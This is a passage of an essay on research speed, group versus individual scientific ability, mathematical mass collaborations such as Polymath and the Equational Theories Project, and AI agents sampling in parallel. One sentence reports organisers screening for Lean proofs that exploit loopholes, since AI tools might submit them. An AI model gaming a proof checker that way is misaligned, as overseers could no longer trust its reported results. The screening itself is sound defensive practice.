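*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for research in which people still do some tasks and AI has unlimited computing power for the others. If people do 20% of the tasks, research can go at most 25 times faster when σ between tasks is 0.5. As σ approaches zero, the ceiling falls to five times, as in the 100-week project.

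In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace computing, from data on staff, wages, computing use and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treated raw computing power as the input, σ was 2.58, so thinking could replace a lot of computing. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

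The two estimates differ because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing as its price fell relative to wages, which suggests that they were using it in place of people. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near that size cost more each year. If computing becomes ten times cheaper and the largest model needs 1,000 times as much of it, the experiment costs 100 times as much. When spending is measured against the price of experiments instead of computing, companies were spending a growing share on experiments even as each one became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

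The data are too limited to decide between the two, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments stayed the same.

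Forethought gives a reason to doubt the second estimate: over the past decade, the number of experiments the world could run at close to the largest scale fell significantly, but algorithmic progress didn't slow. AI researchers could also run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early. Forethought therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 times or higher. A lot depends on whether results from small models hold for large ones, because if they often don't, researchers will still have to run the large experiments.

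Computing for experiments may not be the only constraint. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers shortages of human labour, of computing for training new models, and of computing for running AI researchers. Faster thinking would use more of that last kind of computing.

### Repeating a mistake faster

Thinking faster does not correct a systematic error. Suppose a researcher's estimates of some quantity have a typical random error of ten units and are also, on average, two units too high. Averaging 100 independent estimates reduces the random error to one unit, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to a tenth of a unit, but the result is still about two units too high. A faster mind reaches this wrong answer sooner, and may be more confident in it because its averages agree so closely.

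Experiments often expose such errors, but a fast mind does much more thinking between results. At 1,000 times human speed, a two-week experiment leaves time for 38 years of thought, all of which may rest on an assumption that the result will contradict. Genewein and colleagues raise a similar problem for AI systems that improve themselves. If methods for evaluating new versions don't improve as quickly as the systems do, the process might stall or rapidly make the systems worse.

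A fast mind could use some of its extra time to check its own work. This would catch slips in arithmetic but would be less likely to reveal an assumption the mind didn't know it was making. A thousand people with different training would be more likely to include someone who questioned that assumption.

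## Can many ordinary researchers match one exceptional scientist?

A member who questions a shared assumption helps the group only if the others recognize that she is right. If they outvote her, the group does no better than it would have without her. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how members' contributions combine into one result. His classification helps explain when many ordinary people can match one exceptional person.

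### Sums, best answers and weakest links

In an additive task, the group's result is the sum of what its members do. If an exceptional worker shovels ten times as much snow as an ordinary one, eleven ordinary workers will shovel more than she does. Some research is additive, such as classifying photographs of galaxies or searching through 100 independent cases. Economists' growth models usually count researchers in roughly this way, with some allowance for duplicated work.

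In a disjunctive task, the group has to settle on a single answer, as when ten people work on a mathematics problem and one of them solves it. Adding people raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each person has an independent chance of one in 1,000, a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance and a group of 5,000 has a 99% chance. But if the problem needs an idea that none of them could have, the chance is zero however many people work on it.

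In a conjunctive task, the group does only as well as its weakest member. Suppose mathematicians divide up a proof that fails if any part is wrong. If each gets her part right 99% of the time, a team of 100 produces a correct proof 37% of the time. If the proof has 1,000 parts, a team of 1,000 almost never produces a correct one. One mathematician who got each part right 99.99% of the time would complete all 1,000 correctly about 90% of the time. The team's members could improve their odds by checking one another's work or by giving the easiest parts to the weakest members.

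Steiner called tasks compensatory if the group averages its members' judgments, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. Averaging suits estimates of a quantity but can fail badly on other tasks. If one person in ten has solved an equation and the group averages all ten answers, it loses the correct answer. *Group Problem Solving*, a University of Oregon course outline, lists this mistake among the typical problems of groups. It also gives a formula: actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses.

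### The best of a thousand and the best of a million

We can calculate how much adding researchers helps when only the best result counts. If the quality of each person's result is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the mean, and very few fall more than three away from it.

The best of N results is below some level x only if all N of them are. If Φ(x) is the chance that one draw is below x, the chance that all of them are is Φ(x)^N. At three standard deviations above the mean, Φ(x) is 0.99865, and 0.99865^1,000 is about 0.26. So the best of 1,000 people exceeds three standard deviations about 74% of the time. Averaging over every possible level gives

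expected maximum = ∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The last column below converts the answers to a scale like that of IQ tests, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, though no IQ test can measure people at the far end of it.

| People | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | On an IQ-like scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
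| 10 | 1.5 | 123 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 149 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 173 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 | 191 |

Going from one person to 1,000 raises the expected best result by 3.2 standard deviations, but going on to a million raises it by only another 1.6. A crowd would therefore struggle to match a mind far outside the human range. We would need about 10^23 people to expect even one result ten standard deviations above the mean.

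The calculation assumes people's results are independent, but researchers with the same teachers and textbooks tend to get stuck in the same places. If half the variance in their results comes from something they all share, the expected best falls to 2.3 standard deviations for 1,000 people and 3.4 for a million.

It also assumes that somebody can recognise the best result. If judges' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the result they rank first will on average be only half as far above the mean as the best one, or 1.6 standard deviations for 1,000 people. A proof checker would avoid this loss when the result is a formal proof. No comparable tool exists for picking the most promising of 1,000 research proposals.

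Nobody knows whether a bell curve describes the ability to make discoveries, especially at its far end, where there are few people to measure. If extreme ability is more common than the curve implies, the best of a million could be much further ahead of the best of 1,000.

### Groups that beat their best member

The calculation treats people as working separately, but a group whose members talk to each other might do better than any of them would alone. In 2006, Patrick Laughlin and three colleagues tested this by asking 760 students to solve a code in which the letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9. On each trial, the students proposed a sum in letters, such as A + D, and received the answer in letters. They then guessed what one letter stood for and learned whether they were right.

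Groups of three, four or five cracked the code in fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone. The groups proposed more complex sums, each of which revealed more about the code. Pairs did only about as well as the better of two individuals, and groups of five did no better than groups of three, so the gain from discussion stopped growing at three people. The students could see at once whether an idea worked, which is often impossible in research.

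A team can beat its best member by recognising the right answer when any member knows it, without having any idea that no member had alone. In an earlier study that looks even more favourable to groups, published in 1989, Larry Michaelsen and colleagues had students take a test alone and then retake it in teams, and 215 of 222 teams scored higher than their best member. Scott Tindale and James Larson objected that different members know the answers to different questions. If three people each know a random 60% of the answers, together they will know about 94% of them.

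### Why scientific output is so unequal

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. If this pattern held exactly and nobody wrote more than 100 papers, the 6% of authors with at least ten papers would write about 45% of the total.

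William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, suggested in 1957 that the abilities needed to publish a paper multiply instead of adding up. He listed eight, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and profiting from criticism. If so, a scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 26 times as much, because 1.5^8 is 25.6.

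Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. Suppose the natural logarithm of output has a standard deviation of one. The best of 1,000 scientists, expected to be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, would publish about 25 times as much as the median scientist. All 1,000 together would publish about 1,650 times as much as the median. If the goal is only to produce more papers, a large group therefore easily outperforms one exceptional scientist, even with inequality this extreme.

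Shockley's argument also suggests that, on a single paper, eight people who each excelled at one ability could match someone who excelled at all eight, provided they lost nothing in handing the work over. Dividing the work this way seems plausible for writing and revising, but less so for choosing a problem and recognising a result, which probably draw on the same understanding of the subject.

Differences in scientists' output may overstate differences in their ability. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that eminent scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work. The credit brings them money and staff, which help them publish more. Laboratory heads also put their names on papers that others did most of the work on.

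### Many modest contributions or a few great ones

In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. Sociologists now call this the Ortega hypothesis. On this view, great discoveries depend on a mass of modest, specialised work, much of it little known.

Multiple discoveries, in which people reach the same idea independently, offer some support for the view that many ordinary researchers can match one exceptional scientist. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. If two people reach an idea independently, neither was indispensable to it. Merton reported in 1961 that he and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and a few had as many as nine.

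These numbers don't show that every discovery was inevitable, because chance would produce a similar pattern, as the historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples, about 184 apples will have two people reaching for them, about 61 will have three, and about 368 will have none. Lists of multiple discoveries leave out ideas that only one person had, and they can't include ideas that nobody had.

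Merton still thought genius mattered. He and Barber found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, which he shared with a total of 30 other scientists. Some of the 30 were also geniuses, and others were merely talented. Merton concluded that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. For example, if Kelvin had an even chance of making some discovery and an ordinary physicist had a one-in-1,000 chance, about 693 ordinary physicists would together match his chance.

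In 1972 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the Ortega hypothesis, that science advances largely through the work of many ordinary researchers, by looking at whose work physicists cited. Even minor papers mostly cited a small number of eminent physicists, and the Coles suggested that science might advance as fast with fewer scientists. The opposing view, that progress comes mainly from a few great scientists, became known as the Newton hypothesis.

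Citations seem to support the Newton hypothesis, but they are an incomplete record of what a scientist relied on. Scientists rarely cite the technician who purified a sample, or the routine measurements behind a number in a handbook. They may also cite an author because she is famous.

The Coles' suggestion about the number of researchers is harder to assess. In the bell-curve model, cutting a million researchers to half a million lowers the expected level of the best one only from 4.9 to 4.7 standard deviations above the mean. But unless someone could pick out the best researchers in advance, the cut would also halve the number of people above any given level, so problems that needed one of them would presumably take longer to solve.

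### What happens when a star dies

Economists have tried to measure what exceptional scientists contribute by studying what happens after they die. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed 5,267 collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who had died suddenly while still active. They compared these researchers with similar collaborators of eminent scientists who were still alive.

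After a star scientist died, collaborators' output fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover, with papers in prominent journals counted more heavily. Part of the drop came from losing joint papers, but the collaborators' output without the star also fell by about 5%. Output fell by 12% among the quarter of collaborators whose research topics were closest to the star's. Those who had worked at the same institution as the star lost no more than the rest, and the star's connections to funding bodies made no clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues therefore think the collaborators had lost a source of ideas.

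The average star in the data had 47 coauthors. If they were all about equally productive, the loss was roughly the output of two to four of them, plus the star's own. That is a substantial effect for one person, but a modest number of good researchers could make up for it. The measure only adds up output, so it doesn't show whether the star would have made a discovery that nobody else could.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined what happened to the wider field after each of 452 stars died while still active. They used software that matches papers by their words and keywords to identify 3,076 narrow subfields around these stars' recent papers, and 31,142 similar subfields around papers by stars who had not died.

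After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield, while everyone else published more, by 8.6% on average according to the working paper. The subfield as a whole grew compared with control subfields. Much of the new work came from people in other fields. It drew on different earlier research and was unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used money or journals to keep outsiders away, and they think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader.

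This is good evidence that a field can replace a star scientist's papers, and that a star can hold back some ideas while contributing others. It is weaker evidence that ordinary scientists can replace a star, because the newcomers may have included other exceptional people, and nobody knows what the dead scientists would have discovered.

### Large teams and small teams

In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) found that small teams make more of the discoveries that change a field than large teams do. We might expect the opposite if numbers could replace individual talent. They published a revised version, based on 65 million papers, patents and software projects, in *Nature* in 2019.

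They measured whether a paper replaced earlier work or built on it. Let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The disruption index is

D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

An index of 1 means that later scientists cited the paper but none of the work it built on, while −1 means that they always cited it together with some of that work. If F is 60 and B and R are both 20, the index is 0.4.

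In the 2017 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues found that papers by single authors were as likely as those by teams of five to be among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive. Nearly two-thirds of the relationship between team size and disruption remained when they compared papers by the same person and controlled for subject.

Other researchers have questioned the result because both teams and reference lists have grown over time. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) reports that after adjusting for such changes, disruption rises slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations from two authors to 25. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that counting only five years of citations can produce a misleading rise, since small teams' work may take a decade or more to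 have its effect.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle whether larger teams produce less disruptive research by running 320 versions of the analysis on 108,322 papers. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 versions and significantly more disruptive in 38. Of the 60 versions they considered most defensible, 58 showed a significant negative effect and none a positive one.

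But the effect was tiny. On average across those 60 versions, a team of seven scored about 5% of a standard deviation below a team of two, while the gap between a median author and one at the 90th percentile was 30%. If the index measures anything useful, a team's membership seems to matter much more than its size.

The dispute resumed in October 2026, when Huang and Xie (2026) analysed 47 million papers in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They attributed the finding that larger teams are less disruptive to the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more papers, and the more a paper cites, the more likely papers citing it are to also cite one of its references, which lowers its disruption score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until every team size had lists of similar length, larger teams scored as more disruptive.

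They also devised a new index, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. The new index rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It distinguished prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than the original index did.

Lin, Yang and Wu replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026) that the new index makes nearly every important paper look disruptive. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a discovery, and 100 of them also cite one of its references, which has no other citations. The other 900 cite the discovery but not the reference, so the score for that reference is (900 − 100) ÷ 1,000, or 0.8, even though nobody has stopped citing it. Most papers have many references like this. The new index classed as disruptive 106 of the 107 Nobel-winning papers that the old index had classed as building on earlier work.

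Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists, using 9.4 million articles. Teams were still more likely than single authors to write papers in the bottom 5% of the original index, which are the papers that build most strongly on earlier work. That answers part of the challenge, but it doesn't show who writes the most disruptive papers. It is still unclear whether adding people makes a team more or less likely to overturn a field. Large teams also choose different problems and have more money, so even an agreed measure of disruption wouldn't isolate the effect of team size.

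### A crowd without exceptional members

Nobel-winning papers have more authors than comparable papers, an average of 6.45 against 2.22 in Huang and Xie's data, but those authors include Nobel laureates. When a star scientist dies, thousands of other elite scientists are still at work. Even Polymath, an open online collaboration in mathematics, had two Fields medallists among its leading contributors. None of these studies compares a genius with a crowd that has no exceptional members, and sizeable human groups usually have some.

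The expected-maximum calculation has the same problem, since it draws from the whole population. If we exclude everyone more than two standard deviations above the mean, about 2.3% of people, the best of a million drawn from the rest will be just under two standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.9. Bostrom's MegaEarth doesn't help either, because its 700,000 scientists of Newton's or Einstein's rank might be doing most of the work that matters.

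That limit of two standard deviations applies only if lasting ability determines results. Luck also matters, since an ordinary researcher may happen to put the right facts together. Enough ordinary researchers can match an exceptional scientist whose only advantage is having good ideas more often, as 693 matched Kelvin in the example, but not one who has ideas that none of them would ever have.

A direct test would be difficult. Organisers could give 1,000 ordinary mathematicians a problem that an exceptional one had solved in secret. But the organisers would have to decide beforehand who was ordinary, and if one of the 1,000 solved it, critics could say she had been exceptional all along. Whole brain emulations would make the test easier, because a million copies of one ordinary mathematician would not include an unrecognised genius.

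## What has mass collaboration in mathematics achieved?

Since 2009, mathematicians have opened several research problems to anyone who wanted to help. In January of that year Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, asked on his blog whether "massively collaborative mathematics" was possible. Michael Nielsen, in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, quotes Gowers as asking about a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks". The search for large prime numbers, by contrast, has many separate parts that can be shared among thousands of home computers.

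Gowers hoped that a large group could pool its thoughts efficiently enough to work almost like one very capable mathematician. With more people, someone is more likely to have a lucky idea. People also know different things, and those who are good at proposing ideas aren't always good at finding faults in them.

### The first Polymath project

For the first attempt, Polymath1, Gowers chose a theorem about noughts and crosses in many dimensions. On the ordinary board of nine squares, we can keep at most six, or two-thirds of the board, without leaving a complete line of three. Removing the three squares of a diagonal does this, because every line crosses it. We can add dimensions by giving each cell a longer address. In six dimensions an address has six digits, each of them 1, 2 or 3, so there are 729 cells.

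To make a line, we write an address with one or more blanks, then fill all the blanks with 1, then with 2, then with 3. On the flat board, "2_" gives 21, 22 and 23, which is a row, and "_ _" gives 11, 22 and 33, which is a diagonal. (The other diagonal doesn't count.) In six dimensions, we can keep at most 450 of the 729 cells, about 62%, without keeping a complete line. According to the density Hales–Jewett theorem, this proportion falls to zero as the number of dimensions grows. On a big enough board, even a set containing only one cell in a million must include a complete line. The full theorem covers addresses built from any fixed number of different digits, not just three.

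Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved the theorem in 1991 with advanced tools from another branch of mathematics. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof of the three-digit case and suggested a way to look for one.

The rules called for small contributions. One allowed a thought to be "tentative, incomplete, or even incorrect", and another described the ideal comment as a "quantum of progress" (Martin and Pease, *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, 2013). The rules also discouraged people from working alone for long without reporting back, according to Varshney's *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012).

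Gowers and Nielsen described the Polymath project's blogs and wiki as a "collective short-term working memory" in an essay that Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009) reprints in part. The blogs and wiki were probably closer to a shared notebook, because each participant could still connect only a few of the recorded ideas at once.

The discussion opened on 1 February 2009. Nielsen's *Introduction to the Polymath Project* reports that six people left 24 comments on the first day, among them a school teacher, a graduate student and four professors. Four days later Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, started a parallel discussion on his own blog about boards with few dimensions. On 10 March, after 37 days, Gowers announced that he was confident they had a proof. By then 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments containing 170,000 words. They had proved the full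 theorem instead of the three-digit case, using a different approach from the one Gowers had suggested.

### Who did the work

Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but he wrote that "the number settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally". Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* reported that six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, counted 23 people with notable contributions on the project's own timeline, though he admitted this was a crude measure.

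Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, analysed the comments and how they referred to one another. Pease, Martin and colleagues (2020) summarise the results in *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice*. Gowers and Tao led the project, perhaps with a third person, but some people who wrote only a few comments made very important ones. A participant's seniority was unrelated to how much they contributed or how important their contributions were. So the decisive ideas came mostly from a small core of experts, but not always from the most eminent or those who commented most.

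The core group formed very early, and joining later was hard. At 200 words a minute, someone arriving on the last day would have needed 14 hours to read the comments and far longer to follow the mathematics. This limits how many people can take part in practice, since each new comment adds to what everyone else has to read.

A few people also seem to do more of the work when the problems are harder. Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, compared the Polymath research projects with "mini-polymaths", in which volunteers solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems in the same way. A few people dominated the research projects much more than the olympiad ones.

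Still, the core group found the format remarkably fast. Gowers compared ordinary research to pushing a car and Polymath to driving one.

### From 70 million to 4,680

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Before 2013, nobody had proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed number, however large. In May of that year Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million.

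Zhang used patterns of numbers that can slide along the number line. The pattern 0, 2, 6 can land on three primes, such as 5, 7 and 11. The pattern 0, 2, 4 can do so only at 3, 5 and 7, because one of its numbers is always divisible by three. Zhang showed that if a pattern has 3.5 million numbers and no obstruction of this kind, it lands on at least two primes infinitely often. The gap between those two primes is at most the width of the pattern.

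He hadn't tried to make the bound small, and other mathematicians soon began to lower it. They could look for a narrower pattern, or show that a pattern with fewer numbers was enough. Participants in the resulting project, Polymath8, tell its history in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014):

| Bound on the gap | Who reached it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | Zhang | First proof of any bound |
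| 59,470,640 | Scott Morrison | Slightly narrower pattern |
| 48,112,378 | Polymath8 | 2.9 million numbers in the pattern |
| about 390,000 | Polymath8 | 34,429 numbers |
| 4,680 | Polymath8 | 632 numbers |
| 600 | James Maynard | New method |
| 246 | Polymath8 with Maynard | New method improved |

The work divided unusually well. Participants formed five groups, an arrangement Tao compared to a factory production line. Three groups worked on how evenly primes are spread among certain sequences of numbers. A fourth used each improvement to reduce the number of entries in the pattern, and the fifth looked for the narrowest pattern of that size. For several weeks the record fell almost daily. The first draft of the paper was 163 pages long, but nobody had to absorb all of it during the research.

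Tao estimated that the project had "perhaps a dozen or two active participants". It also attracted specialists who had not planned to take part. Janos Pintz supplied a better way to control an error that had begun to hold the group back. Philippe Michel and three colleagues contributed an improvement. Michel thought they would otherwise never have published it and would probably have forgotten it.

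### Maynard's new method

While the group was writing up the bound of 4,680, Maynard announced a bound of 600. He was a graduate student working on closely related problems when Zhang's result appeared. He had read some of the project's posts but did not join in, and he intended to avoid competing with it. But when he returned to an idea he had dropped several months earlier, he saw how to overcome the obstacle that had stopped him.

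Maynard's method didn't need the results about the spread of primes that were the hardest part of Zhang's proof and that the group had spent months sharpening. It also showed for the first time that three, four or any larger number of primes occur infinitely often within a stretch of some fixed length. Tao independently came to similar conclusions, though without Maynard's exact numbers. Green (2014) credits both men in *Bounded gaps between primes* and calls the new proof much simpler.

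The group had reduced Zhang's bound by a factor of about 15,000, but it had nearly exhausted what his method could do, and further progress looked very hard. Maynard's method reduced the group's bound only by a factor of about eight, but it gave the project a new starting point. He joined a second phase of the project, which spent about eight months lowering the bound from 600 to 246.

If a strong unproved conjecture about primes is true, the improved method gives a bound of six. A known obstruction prevents arguments of this type from going lower, so proving the twin prime conjecture will take another new idea, no matter how many people refine this method.

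Polymath8 is good evidence that a group can improve a known method much faster than its members would separately. Tao thought that the usual series of short papers might have taken years to make the same progress. The project is weaker evidence that new methods have to come from individuals, because Tao was leading the group when he found his version of the new method, and the participants came up with new tricks in the second phase. But the two people who found the method were already experts on the problem, and neither found it by adding small comments to a public discussion.

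### Projects that stalled

Polymath4 looked for a fast method of finding a prime of at least a given length without using randomness. The participants published a modest partial result but didn't beat the best existing method. Polymath7 tried to prove a conjecture about where the hottest and coldest points of a triangular plate end up as heat spreads through it. The project began well and then stalled, though another mathematician later used some of its ideas in a separate paper.

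Polymath describes a common pattern in which promising ideas met obstacles that seemed insurmountable, and then too little attention remained to sustain the work. Pease and colleagues say that these projects failed because they lacked a necessary breakthrough, not because of the format. They may be right about the format, but their explanation also means that having many good mathematicians was not enough to produce the missing idea.

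The format may have been partly responsible, though. Kloumann and colleagues point out that the rules encouraged quick, small comments, whereas mathematicians more often make progress by thinking alone for long periods. Emmanuel Kowalski, who worked on Polymath8, found it difficult to follow such a discussion closely for more than a few days.

Andrew Sutherland, another participant, listed what had made Polymath8 suitable for mass collaboration: the problem was famous, a single number measured progress, the work split into nearly independent parts, and Tao was an excellent leader. Most research problems lack at least one of these. When a problem needs one new idea, for example, people have no number to measure their progress while they look for it.

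### Twenty-two million questions

In September 2024 Tao launched the Equational Theories Project, which had far more parts to divide among contributors. It concerned magmas, which are collections of things with an operation, written ◇ here, that combines any two of them into one. Some magmas obey the law x ◇ y = y ◇ x, some obey x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, and many obey neither. There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use the operation at most four times. The aim was to determine, for every ordered pair of these laws, whether a magma that obeys the first must also obey the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

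One counterexample is enough to show that the answer is no. If x ◇ y is the average of x and y, the order doesn't matter, so the first law holds. But 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is 1 while (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is 2, so the second law fails. Showing that the answer is yes requires a proof that covers every magma. No computer program can settle all questions of this kind, and the participants couldn't know in advance which ones would be hard.

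The project finished on 14 April 2025. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the answer was yes for 37% of the pairs and no for the rest. Many answers followed from others. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and reversing the order of the operation in both laws turns one answer into another. Direct proofs of 10,657 implications gave all 8.2 million positive answers. For the negative ones, a program could test small magmas by brute force, and a single magma could settle many pairs.

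Automated theorem provers, which search for proofs without human help, found a complete set of the positive answers very quickly. People developed the methods for finding counterexamples, decided where to apply the provers, and turned some of the machine proofs into ones that humans could follow. Perhaps two dozen negative answers each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest took several months, combined many of the project's methods and filled more than 4,000 lines of code.

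One question and its mirror image remain open in a version of the problem restricted to finite magmas. The participants suspect the answer is no, but most of their techniques don't work on this question.

### How strangers came to trust each other's proofs

Polymath8 depended on people checking one another. Kowalski checked the whole paper line by line, recalculating every number, and found only one minor mistake. The referees found a few more. Kowalski warned that a similar paper without a guide as strong as Tao might contain serious errors if its authors worked separately and didn't fully master every part.

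That kind of checking would not have worked for 22 million answers. A moderator spending one minute on each would have needed 42 years without a break. The project also had more than fifty contributors with very different backgrounds, many of whom didn't know one another. So the organisers required everyone to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a program called a proof checker can check each logical step.

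Contributors discussed ideas in a chat forum. The organisers posted tasks on a public website, where a script let only one person claim each task at a time. When somebody submitted a proof, a computer checked it, and people reviewed it before adding it to the shared collection. Later contributors could use the result without knowing who had proved it or whether that person was reliable.

This removes much of the weakest-link problem of dividing up a proof. In the earlier example of 1,000 mathematicians who each get their part right 99% of the time, a checker would reject the ten or so wrong parts, and their authors could try again until every part was right.

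A proof checker also has limits. It doesn't help someone who has no idea what to try next, and people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. The organisers ran a second program to catch proofs that exploited loopholes, because they thought AI tools might submit them. They also used programs outside Lean to derive the full set of 22 million answers from the ones they had formally proved.

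Bolan and colleagues compare their work with the Busy Beaver Challenge, which asked how long a very simple computer with five internal states can run before it stops. Volunteers analysed about 180 million such machines and found the answer, 47,176,870 steps. They also checked the final proof by computer.

### What has followed

A project to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean has already adopted the system for sharing out tasks. That project needs a great deal of skilled work, but Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor supplied the decisive ideas in the 1990s.

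Other collaborations have formed around a website where Thomas Bloom collects the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On 31 October 2025 it listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). In that paper, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe finding published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. A crowd can waste a lot of effort because no member has read the right paper, but a larger crowd is more likely to include somebody who has. In Polymath8, readers soon pointed out that an earlier paper already contained one of the group's improvements.

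*CrowdMath* (2026) presents a dataset of discussions from a student programme that MIT PRIMES and the Art of Problem Solving have run since 2016. Each year the students work together online on a few unsolved problems. Each post has a label for its role, such as starting the discussion that leads to a proof, making partial progress, completing the proof or claiming an incorrect one. Researchers could use these labels to study whether the people who start a successful line of thought also finish it.

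### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played White against a crowd on Microsoft's website. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries played Black, choosing each move by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

The average voter would have lost to Kasparov quickly. The crowd did much better because it had expert advisers, who recommended moves before each vote, and an online forum where strong players shared their analysis. One of the advisers, Irina Krush, was 15 and already a former American women's champion. The crowd followed her advice for about forty moves, starting with the tenth, when she suggested a new idea in the opening.

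So Kasparov was playing less against 50,000 ordinary players than against a team of experts whose advice most voters accepted. Each pair of moves took about two days, which helped the team by giving it time to compare many lines of analysis. But Kasparov could read the forum. The voters also had no reliable way to tell which of two plausible moves was better, whereas a proof checker would settle the equivalent question in mathematics.

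### Volunteers, chosen problems and famous leaders

These projects, like the studies of eminent scientists, don't test whether a crowd without exceptional members can match an outstanding individual. Nobody gave the same problems to Tao alone, or to the same group without him. CrowdMath is closer to a crowd without famous members, but students who volunteer for mathematical research are not typical, and its organisers choose problems they consider approachable.

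The organisers of the other projects also picked problems they thought would suit a group. Mathematicians had already found elementary proofs of theorems close to density Hales–Jewett, and Tao's team chose the questions about magmas partly because a crowd and a computer could share the work. We can therefore learn little from these successes about how a crowd would do on a problem chosen at random, or one where every expert was stuck.

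In other ways, large groups may be able to achieve more than these projects suggest. The participants were volunteers with other work, and some were taking a risk. Maynard and Pace Nielsen had no permanent posts and knew that hiring or tenure committees might give them little credit. Every mistake also remained public. A group with more time, no careers to protect and a proof checker for every step might get considerably further.

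The collaborations were also small. Polymath1 had fewer than fifty active participants and the Equational Theories Project a little over fifty, so neither shows what thousands of mathematicians could do with a single hard problem. The Kasparov game involved thousands of people, but most of them only voted.

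## How much do AI agents gain from working in parallel?

An AI company can start thousands of copies of a model to work on one hard problem, whereas nobody has ever put thousands of skilled mathematicians to work on one. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code, and use the results to decide what to do next. Agents can attempt the same task separately, or they can work as a team and exchange messages.

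### Independent attempts

The simplest method is parallel sampling, which means making many separate attempts and keeping the best or most common answer. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The earlier figures for researchers working separately on one problem came from the same formula. With p = 0.01, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and with p = 0 the chance is zero however many attempts are made.

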